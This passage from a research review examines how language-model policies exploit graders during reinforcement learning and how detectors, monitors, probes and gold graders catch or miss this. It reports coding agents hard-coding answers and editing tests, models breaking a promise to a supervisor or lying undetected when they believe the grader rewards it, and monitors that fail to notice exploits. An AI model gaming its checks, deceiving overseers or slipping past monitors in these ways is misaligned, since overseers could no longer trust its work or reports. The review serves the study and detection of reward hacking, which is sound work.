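The researchers tried to fix this by multiplying the variety bonus by the response's similarity to the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The policy then produced padding that resembled the prompt. In one response, it correctly calculated that Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to 5 hours, then made up and solved a problem about how long Bobby had to walk his dog. The response ended with a second marked answer, 14, so it could count as correct only if the checker read the first one.

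The exploit did not appear when a reward model scored the entire response. With that grader, the method modestly increased variety on school arithmetic. Distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are different, rose from 0.32 under ordinary GRPO to 0.42. The score for the best of ten attempts rose from 87.9 to 91.2, while the score for a single attempt barely changed. But this solution requires a reward model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many reasoning tasks are graded only on the final answer.

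The padded responses would have scored higher on several common measures of diversity, because the unrelated text adds new words and moves the embeddings apart. The retrieval test from *RAGEN-2* would probably still match each response to its prompt, because the response begins by solving the problem. Counting solution methods would be more reliable, since padding adds no new way to calculate the number of coins.

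A policy can also satisfy a variety reward without becoming very varied. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city 100 times. A model trained with GRPO recommended Tokyo 97 times. A model rewarded for the average distance between responses recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, because two groups of answers that are far apart are enough for a high average. A model trained with the determinant formula named eleven cities, although 45 of its answers were Budapest. A developer who used average distance as both the reward and the test for collapse would have overestimated the second model's variety.

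### Safeguards for variety rewards

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that rewards each response for its distance from the most similar of five others. To earn this reward, a response must reach a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. The method also penalises excessive length, formatting problems and answers in the wrong language. Without the language penalty, the policy mixed languages in some cases, which lowered quality. This probably happened because the embedding model treated a change of language as a change of meaning.

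Removing quality from the reward gave the most varied outputs of any version tested and the lowest accuracy in ordinary use. With all the safeguards in place, the method increased both variety and average accuracy on seven general benchmarks for every model tested. Quality still fell on some open-ended tasks. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, one model's embedding-based diversity rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. This may be an ordinary trade-off, or the reward model used in training may have failed to detect some loss of quality.

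One of the paper's examples also shows a pattern that a diversity score could miss. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but three of the titles contained the word "night" and a fourth contained "midnight".

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses other safeguards. It caps the variety reward, reduces its weight as training goes on and gives it only to correct answers. This last condition would not have stopped the padding about Bobby's dog, because the answer to the original question was correct, but the cap would have limited how much reward the padding could add. Hu and colleagues' bonus for rare solution methods should be harder to exploit with padding, as long as the language model sorting the solutions ignores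 irrelevant text.

### Exploits fitted to the task

Outputs can also stay varied without any reward for variety, if each task needs a different exploit. There are many examples in programming, where a program can pass a task's tests without solving the general problem.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit most of the tests. They kept some tests hidden, and people reviewed any suspicious solutions. The researchers counted hard-coding the expected answers or changing the testing procedure as reward hacking. They put partial heuristics, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones, in a separate category of misaligned behaviour.

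Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In some of these, the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it from the tests. The table shows how many solutions of each kind three agents from 2025 produced.

| Type of solution | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
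|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited tests, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial heuristics, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Edited tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial heuristics, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Across the three agents, hard-coding occurred in about 1% of attempts at clear problems and 33% of attempts at ambiguous ones. The ambiguous sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that faults in particular tests led to much of the hard-coding. Hard-coded answers differ from problem to problem because the tests do. Only 14 of 462 solutions were clear cases of reward hacking, so they would have little effect on the average similarity of the whole set even if they looked alike.

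Gabor and colleagues tested these agents as finished products, without training them on the benchmark. The rates therefore show how often the agents used such exploits when they had the chance, not how often training would reinforce them.

The same kind of exploit can produce either varied or similar outputs. A program that lists the expected answers has to be rewritten for every problem, but one that looks them up in the test file could be nearly the same each time. Likewise, an agent could tamper with tests by disabling a check specific to one task or by making the same edit in every task. A measure of similarity across prompts is much more likely to catch exploits that are reused.

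*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types of exploit in programming work. They include tampering with tests, submitting poor solutions that still score well, using leaked information and manipulating the environment in which the code runs. Some would leave a recognisable style, such as flooding a program with comments, while others depend on what is available in a particular task. Language models had more trouble identifying context-dependent exploits than mechanical ones such as changing a test.

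The benchmark contains 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them free of exploits. About 39% of the records show more than one type of exploit. The researchers had a language model write the sessions and told it to make them diverse, and three software engineers then checked them for realism. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how common or varied exploits are in practice. The list of exploit types is better evidence of how many forms exploitation can take.

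Outside programming, a policy might exploit a judge with persuasive wrong answers. For example, the problem might be to count the pairs of integers, both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, and the two factors give 67 and 51 pairs. The correct total is 117, because (0, 0) appears in both lists. A fluent solution that counted (0, 0) twice would give 118, and a judge without an answer key might accept it. The same mistake would be useless on most other problems, so a policy that earned reward this way would need a different plausible error each time, and its solutions could be as varied as correct ones.

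### Models that reason about the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and adapt to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* presents a way to measure this tendency. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published the paper in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

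A model can seek reward without exploiting the grader. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal. They behave differently when the reward-seeking model believes that reward and the intended goal conflict, so the researchers created such conflicts.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents indicated that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed those preferences. Both sets of documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the models could not imitate an example. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by promising a supervisor not to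 use a certain tool and then using it.

The models were early and late checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

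The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less over training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had become more responsive to the documents in general.

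The evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

A reward-seeking model need not settle on a template, because what it believes the grader rewards can change from task to task. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint disregarded the user's request. In another, a model found a hidden grading script that checked for a certain piece of text processing, and added that processing to a program that had no use for it. Both outputs came from putting the grader ahead of the user, but they have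 nothing obvious in common.

The model's written reasoning might reveal this common cause in some cases but not all. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They must therefore have taken some of those actions without stating any reasoning about the grader.

Reward-seeking can still make outputs alike if the model believes the grader has the same preference everywhere. After reading that the grader favoured single quotation marks, one late checkpoint used them for every piece of text in a program. A model that followed its developer would be just as consistent if it believed the developer preferred them, so the uniform style would not show whether the model was following the grader or the developer.

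Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from a narrow habit of cheating, such as always skipping difficult tests, which would be easier to spot as repetition. But learning to cheat may lead to reward-seeking. They tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until it learned to pass by modifying the test files. On short programming tasks, reversing the grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's choice between two ways of writing a loop by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 86 points for the model that had learned to cheat. The invented documents never mentioned modifying tests, so this model had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. The same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase, from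 2 to 15 points.

### Universal and task-specific flaws

These cases suggest that exploitation should make outputs alike across prompts when one flaw rewards the same output on all of them. Outputs can stay varied when each task has its own flaw, or when exploiting the same flaw requires a different output each time.

The number of times each exploit can be rewarded in training supports this. Lyu and colleagues used 2,229 training problems at each level of difficulty, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Over 300 steps, each problem came up about four times and got about 34 rollouts. In their main runs, every trick that took over had first collected at least 234 rewarded responses. A universal trick such as "{" can collect these from many problems, but a text that works on only one problem could earn at most about 34 rewards. It might need fewer, since it has to take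 over only one prompt, but it has little chance to spread to others. A general method, such as copying expected answers from the tests, can spread while producing a different text for each problem.

A grading flaw specific to one task can still make the outputs for that task look alike. For example, all eight rollouts for a programming problem might hard-code the same answers, but eight correct programs could look just as similar.

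An important exception to the rule is that a universal flaw can reward outputs for being different. Chen and colleagues found padding that could work on any arithmetic problem, yet the variety bonus encouraged the policy to keep changing it. The random characters among Lyu and colleagues' tricks are a simpler case, since they differ from problem to problem. In both cases the outputs share a method, which a measure of wording or meaning can easily miss.

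The evidence for the two halves of the rule is uneven. Several training runs show policies settling on a common form when one flaw can be exploited on many prompts, including runs in which researchers predicted the phrase that would be rewarded. The claim that outputs can stay varied when exploits are task-specific rests mostly on reasoning about what such exploits require. Neither Gabor and colleagues nor Deshpande and colleagues measured how similar the exploiting outputs were, and Højmark and colleagues measured the models' choices, not the variety of their text. A direct test would be to train the same policy against two graders, one that accepts the same wrong answer on every problem and one that accepts a different wrong answer on each, and then compare how similar the outputs become across prompts.

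## How well do formulaic outputs predict exploitation?

Some policies exploit a grader with varied outputs, and many sound training runs end in formulaic ones. Formulaic outputs are therefore only inconclusive evidence of exploitation, and that evidence is weaker the more often they appear in sound runs.

Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 training runs, the policy exploits its grader in 10. Outputs look formulaic in 9 of those 10 runs, but also in 60 of the other 90. Of the 69 runs with formulaic outputs, only 9 involve exploitation, or about 13%. That is only slightly above the 10% rate across all runs, so formulaic outputs provide very little evidence of exploitation here, even though they appear in nearly every exploited run.

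Repeating the same complete reply to unrelated questions might be a more precise sign of exploitation. Suppose this also happens in 9 of the exploited runs, but in only 5 of the sound ones. Then 9 of the 14 runs with this sign, or about 64%, are exploited. Both signs appear in the same number of exploited runs, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the false alarms.

In general, the odds of exploitation after seeing a sign are

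odds before × (share of exploited runs with the sign ÷ share of sound runs with the sign).

The starting odds of exploitation are 1 to 9. The first sign multiplies them by 0.90/0.67, or 1.35, and the second by 0.90/0.056, or about 16. If half of all runs involved exploitation, 57% of runs with the first sign would be exploiting the reward, as would 94% of runs with the second. An audit of which tricks a judge accepts, and how often the policy produces them, can help a developer estimate the starting odds.

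For token entropy, the real share of false alarms may be higher than 60 in 90. Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall nearly to zero in all 11 models they trained on mathematics and programming, where graders are mostly reliable. If entropy falls this way in every run, whether or not the model is exploiting the reward, the fall is not evidence of exploitation.

### Adding a known flaw to a judge

To test a warning sign, researchers need runs in which they know whether and when exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) produces such runs with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known flaw to an AI judge. The reward is one judge's score of the answer against a rubric, plus 0.5 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer.

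The researchers tested four features: certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions, for a total of eight settings. The policy exploited the bonus in six. It did not learn to add friendly closings to its answers to general instructions or to use the fixed layout for medical answers, perhaps because it rarely produced either to begin with.

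The onset of exploitation is the first step at which two measurements, both smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. The first measurement is the average gap between the full reward and the first judge's score. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about one output in five earned it. The second is the share of top-scoring outputs that contain the feature, as detected by a fixed set of text patterns. The researchers calculated onset with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the reference, with the earliest and latest results as a range.

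The first judge's score comes close to a gold grader. In a check of 24 training steps, it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. But it is also part of the training reward, so a policy could exploit its flaws too, and comparing the two scores would not reveal this.

Policies that used stock phrases sometimes still learned something useful. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, the original model scored 42.8, and training without the added flaw raised this to 47.4. The policy that exploited certain words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited friendly closings scored 43.2, both slightly above the original. The policy that exploited self-praise fell to 36.1. All three policies trained on general instructions scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on a test of following instructions, below the original model's 31.7.

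During the first 60 steps of the three runs where exploitation began by step 116, the feature was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. Over the same period in the two self-praise runs, where exploitation began after step 450, it was much less common in successful answers. With only six runs, this pattern is tentative, but it makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever wording comes with them. The features that spread earliest were also the hardest to suspect, since a reader has little reason to worry about a phrase that already appears in decent answers.

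### Change over time or sameness at one moment

Wang, Hao and colleagues used the six exploited runs to test several detectors. Their own detector is an AI agent that reads the training log, which contains the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores at each step. It doesn't see the first judge's score or the bonus separately. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, and measures how common that shortcut is at steps in between to narrow down when it begins to spread.

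They compared the agent with a simpler monitor, a language model that reads three outputs, including the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The table gives the steps at which the simpler monitor and the best version of the agent placed the onset.

| Exploited feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Single-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
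| Friendly closings, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| "Feel free" closings, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| "Empower" and related words, general | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part layout, general | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Self-praise, general | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The single-step monitor missed the exploitation in all three medical runs, even when it could see the scores. A medical answer that ends by inviting the patient to ask more questions looks like ordinary courtesy. It becomes suspicious only when the invitation is rare at step 60 and appears in almost every answer a hundred steps later.

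These results suggest that a change in how often a phrase occurs is more informative than the phrase itself. They don't prove it, because the agent had other advantages. It could run its own calculations and choose which steps to read, and on four of the runs it used about 17 times as many tokens as the monitor. A fairer test would give both detectors the same outputs and remove the step numbers for one of them.

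Comparing only the beginning and end of training is not enough to tell when an exploit began. In a trial during development, an agent built on a different model made only this comparison on the run with "empower" words. It recognised that the policy was exploiting the judge, but put the start at step 631 instead of step 116.

The detectors' explanations raise a more serious doubt. In the run with friendly closings, the best agent estimated the onset to within seven steps but described the shortcut as padding with commentary. In the medical self-praise run, a second version of the agent was only one step off but called the shortcut a formatting template. Both noticed that the style was changing but misidentified what the judge rewarded. Style also changes in runs without exploitation, as a policy settles on a layout or stops producing malformed answers, so an agent that reacts to any such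 change could raise many false alarms.

The experiment cannot show how many, because the researchers tested the detectors only on the six exploited runs. The two runs in which the policy ignored the bonus and the two without any added flaw would have been useful controls.

CHERRL also covers a narrow range of exploits. Most of its added flaws belong to what Wang, Tian and colleagues call feature-level exploitation, in which a policy amplifies surface traits such as politeness or formatting. The other levels in their survey include fabricated reasoning and tampering with tests or tools, which may leave no recurring phrase for an agent to find. The agent's success on the six CHERRL runs is therefore weak evidence of how many exploits of other kinds it would catch.

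### A template shared by honest and dishonest answers

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) offers a rare chance to compare formulaic style with a separate measure of bad behaviour. The researchers trained language models to answer questions where an honest answer would reveal something awkward, such as a data breach. A simulated cheap labeller preferred an unnoticed lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A lie detector flagged suspicious answers for a better labeller, who chose the truth over a flagged lie about 88% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it. The policy could therefore exploit the reward by telling lies that the detector missed.

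To check for reward hacking, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate batches of answers from 0 to 1 on two scales, one for odd text, such as repeated tokens, and one for templated structure and repeated openings or closings. They averaged the two ratings to get the reward hacking score, so a policy could score high just for being formulaic.

The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.30. Nearly all its answers opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of them were truthful. In one, the model admits that a factory employs children under 14, although a hacker has pressured it to deny this. The smallest Llama model scored 0.25. It tended to close by offering more information, and the printed examples are deceptive. In one, it assures a lawyer that all the evidence is safely in the archives, although a document is missing.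 Ranking the two policies by score would therefore wrongly make the Qwen model look more worrying.

In the other models too, honest and deceptive answers received similar style scores, with deceptive ones only slightly higher on average. Making the lie detector more sensitive during training substantially reduced undetected lying, but the style scores showed no consistent trend.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned a high reward whatever the content. That would be exploitation, but of a milder kind than lying. "Unfortunately" may also be a natural way to begin an admission, and the policy may have learned the opening from its fine-tuning data. Comparing the reward model's scores for a set of answers with and without the opening would help to decide between these explanations.

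Model size can make the style score look like a better predictor of exploitation than it is. Among the Llama models, larger ones were both less formulaic and less likely to lie undetected. The two are therefore correlated, but perhaps only because small models do worse on both measures. To be a useful warning sign, the score has to distinguish exploiting policies from others of the same size.

### KL, entropy and falling accuracy

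The same experiments show that KL divergence is a poor guide to exploitation, because policies can diverge equally from their reference models and still differ greatly in how much they exploit the reward. A controller kept every policy's divergence close to 0.15. With the lie detector set to catch 99% of lies in the labelling stage, the rate of undetected lying ranged from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

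A developer who compares similar runs might still learn something from an unusually high KL. When the researchers replaced the controller with a fixed penalty, training with a less sensitive lie detector led to larger KL divergences, because undetected lies earned more reward for each unit of penalty.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends different checks for different symptoms. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma first checks entropy, the spread of rewards and output length, and suggests changing the algorithm's clipping. When reward rises while evaluation results fall, Verma first inspects the components of the reward and audits the policy's behaviour. Verma thus treats an entropy problem as one of stability and suspects the grader mainly when reward and evaluation results diverge.

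A reward that rises while accuracy falls is much closer to direct evidence of exploitation than any measure of style. In one of Verma's runs, this continued for 1,302 steps. Detecting it requires a trusted evaluation, though, and a small one can mislead. Verma also describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. For a policy that is right half the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. A 5-point drop would therefore be well within the noise with 36 samples but reasonably convincing with 500.

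### String searches and probes

If a developer already knows the exploit, a text search is hard to improve on. CHERRL's reference onsets rely on text patterns. Five of the researchers labelled 120 outputs without knowing which training step each came from, and their labels matched in 85% of pairwise comparisons. However, they had a definition of the exploit to work from, while someone investigating an unknown exploit has to find the pattern first.

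A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. It adds little when the exploit is obvious from the output. For example, if a policy earns reward by copying a wrong number from the prompt, a few lines of code can find every case by comparing the number in the output with the one in the prompt. A probe is more promising when the output looks normal, as with a fluent lie.

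The lie detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues used is such a probe. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers from models with more than 1 billion parameters when its training data came from the same dataset as those answers. When the researchers trained it on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers.

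Suppose 10 of 100 answers are lies, the invented base rate used earlier, and the probe catches 9 of them. If it also flags 3% of the 90 truthful answers, about 77% of its warnings are right, but this falls to 25% if it flags 30% of them. A probe that works well on one set of prompts could therefore give mostly false alarms on another while still catching the same share of lies. It also detects lies, not exploitation in general, so it would probably miss a policy that earns reward with honest but empty praise.

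### Predicting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict, before training starts, when exploitation will take over. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes. One let the policy write its own weak tests and pass those, and the other let it write a program that worked only on the examples in the prompt. They define onset as the step at which at least half of all rollouts exploit the loophole.

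SimHack is a simulator that predicts the course of a training run without carrying it out. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will produce a correct solution, an exploit or anything else. The researchers estimate the starting values from the policy's outputs before training. SimHack then draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for that problem and all the others. It learns the size of these adjustments from a few real runs.

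In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85. Estimates based on five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies considerably between runs of the same recipe.

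A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts also mattered. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicts which trick becomes dominant, but they mainly compared competing tricks within the same run, so the two results are compatible.

Deng and colleagues also found that the most common bad output early in training is not always the one that spreads. With the second loophole, many early programs passed the visible examples but were incorrect. Programs with obviously hard-coded answers were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate. Looking for the most frequent pattern early in training would have mostly turned up ordinary mistakes.

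SimHack needs a reliable way to label each rollout as correct or exploiting, so it cannot discover an unknown exploit. It also predicts when exploitation will take over, not whether it will. For runs that never reached onset, the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset, so the reported errors don't measure how well SimHack separates sound runs from exploited ones.

### A test that included sound policies

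*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* makes the clearest use of sound policies as controls, in a small experiment with the word game Wordle. The player guesses a hidden word, and after each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The experiment's flawed score gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. Its measure of real quality rewarded solving the game quickly.

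Seven attempts to produce a lasting exploit with GRPO failed, so the experiment used policies that had learned to exploit the score by imitating a scripted player. In one of the failed attempts, the policy began to drag out its games to collect more reward. The average length rose to six turns but was back to 3.75 by the end of training. A detector that looked for change over time might have raised an alarm midway through this run, even though it ended without exploitation.

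The proposed warning sign was how far a new policy had moved from an earlier, trusted one. The trusted policy played 2,000 games, which were weighted more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to play them. The effective sample size is the share of the games that still carry useful weight. A value near zero means the new policy plays so differently that the old games provide little information about it. The alarm threshold, set in advance, was 0.05. A second measure was the share of the new policy's guesses that the trusted policy would almost never have made.

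| Policy | Effective sample size | Share of unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed score, no lasting exploit | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Genuinely better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse player, no exploit | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exploits the score, plays much worse | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Exploits the score, milder version | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Exploits the score, solves more games but slowly | 0.00 | 0.15 |

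The alarm based on effective sample size flagged all three exploiting policies, but it also flagged the control, a genuinely better player. Without that control, the measure would have seemed to detect exploitation perfectly.

The share of unfamiliar guesses predicted exploitation better. It was at most 0.05 for the sound policies and at least 0.15 for the exploiting ones. But all three exploiting policies had learned from versions of the same scripted player, which chose the guesses with the highest expected flawed score. This measure could miss a policy that exploited the score with familiar words. An eighth policy raised the flawed score without changing real quality, which counts as exploitation under the definition used here but not under the experiment's stricter one. Its share of unfamiliar guesses was 0.12, the same as that of the policy that had merely become worse, so the measure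 can't separate the two.

A further test compared the third exploiting policy with a sound one that had moved about as far from the trusted policy. It checked whether six statistics, including the effective sample size, tracked the gap between the flawed score and real quality more closely than they tracked distance. None did so by the required margin. The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and a single random seed, so its exact values may not carry over to other models. The false alarm for the better player is still a good reason for caution about KL and any other distance measure, because real improvement also moves a policy away from its starting point.

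### The missing error rates

The table shows how far researchers have tested each signal against cases without exploitation.

| Signal | What it requires | Sound cases in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy near zero | Token probabilities | 11 models with mostly reliable graders, none known to exploit them | Appeared in all 11 |
| AI judge's score for formulaic style | A batch of outputs | Truthful answers | Similar scores for truthful and deceptive answers |
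| Monitor that reads single steps | Outputs and written reasoning | None | Missed 3 of 6 exploited runs |
| Agent that compares steps | The training log | None | Detected all 6 exploited runs |
| Probe for lies | Internal activations, labelled lies | Truthful answers | False alarms below 3% on familiar data, above 30% in some transfers |
| Effective sample size | Old games and exact probabilities | 4 policies | Flagged all 3 exploiting policies and 1 of the 4 others |
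| SimHack | Labelled rollouts from earlier runs | Not assessed separately | Median onset off by 11.3% |

None of these studies reports how often distinct-n, a Vendi score or mutual information drops in exploited runs, or how often it drops in sound ones. They therefore give no error rates for using these measures of output variety to detect exploitation, and no measured values to compare with the 13% and 64% in the opening example.

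The 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues would be a good place to start, because a gold grader found exploitation in 12 of them and none in the other 24. A researcher could choose a measure and a threshold in advance, apply them to the outputs and count the alarms in each group. The result would still be rough. Even if the measure raised no false alarms in 24 independent sound runs, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. If one run in ten involved exploitation and the measure caught 90% of those, a 12% false alarm rate would mean that fewer than half of the alarms were correct. The real uncertainty would be larger, because many of the runs began from the same few starting policies.

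## Which follow-up tests tell exploitation from harmless convergence?

Formulaic outputs also appear in sound runs, so they are only a reason to look more closely. Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a policy to answer health questions, with an AI judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Before training, 4% of answers open with "It's completely understandable to be worried about this." By step 250 the share is 40%, and by step 400 every answer starts that way. The judge may be scoring the sentence too highly, readers may like it, or the policy may have picked it up for reasons unrelated to the judge.

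The developer can start with tests that only require rescoring saved answers, and leave retraining until later. All the figures for this policy are invented.

### Compare the scores with a gold grader's

The developer first regrades answers from several points in training with a gold grader and checks whether the original and gold scores move together. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) did this for small policies about the size of GPT-2, using AI judges from Anthropic and OpenAI as the outside measure. The table lists Abahana's names for the four main combinations of score changes and what each would suggest about a repeated phrase.

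| Training score | Outside judge's score | Abahana's name | Likely meaning for a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | The phrase is probably harmless |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | The policy may be exploiting the grader |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | Training has failed, and the phrase isn't paying |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | The grader penalises something good |

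In one case of reward hacking, a user asked about tax software, and the later answer recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't exist. The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 out of 10 to 2 and 4.

Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. In the most aggressive setting, which had no KL penalty, 37 of 256 comparisons showed reward hacking and 27 showed collapse. A developer who sees bad, repetitive text therefore can't assume that it earns reward. Averages can also hide reward hacking, as they did in 3 of 12 settings where only some individual prompts showed it. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, because each judge rated each answer only once. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, total reward hacking cases fell from 127 to 86.

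A gold grader that uses the same rubric as the training judge can find only some errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the answers on the same rubrics. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, the researchers calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

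That comparison reveals mistakes in applying the rubric but not gaps in the rubric itself. To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained against the stronger judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

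The rubrics partly explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking facts or keeping unwanted material out. Such a rubric can reward a line of reassurance but can do little to penalise an unnecessary one. The judges without a rubric may have preferred short answers, since conciseness fell the most, but that preference less easily explains the loss of factual correctness.

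Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer then calculates how probable those answers would be without it:

Δ = average of [ℓ(y|x) − ℓ(y|x, rubric)].

Here ℓ is the policy's average log-probability per token. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero. In each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training. The gap Δ can therefore suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the exploit, and it can't reveal a bad rubric because it is measured against the rubric itself.

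The main weakness of a gold grader is that it may share the training judge's bias. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same for a panel from seven model families. Mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. They recommend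 using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that the judges have in common.

Tracking the scores over time doesn't fully solve this problem. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve by a constant, so it couldn't make the gold score fall while the training score rises. But a bias towards a particular phrase raises the average score more as the phrase spreads, so it could keep the gold score steady while the rest of the answer gets worse.

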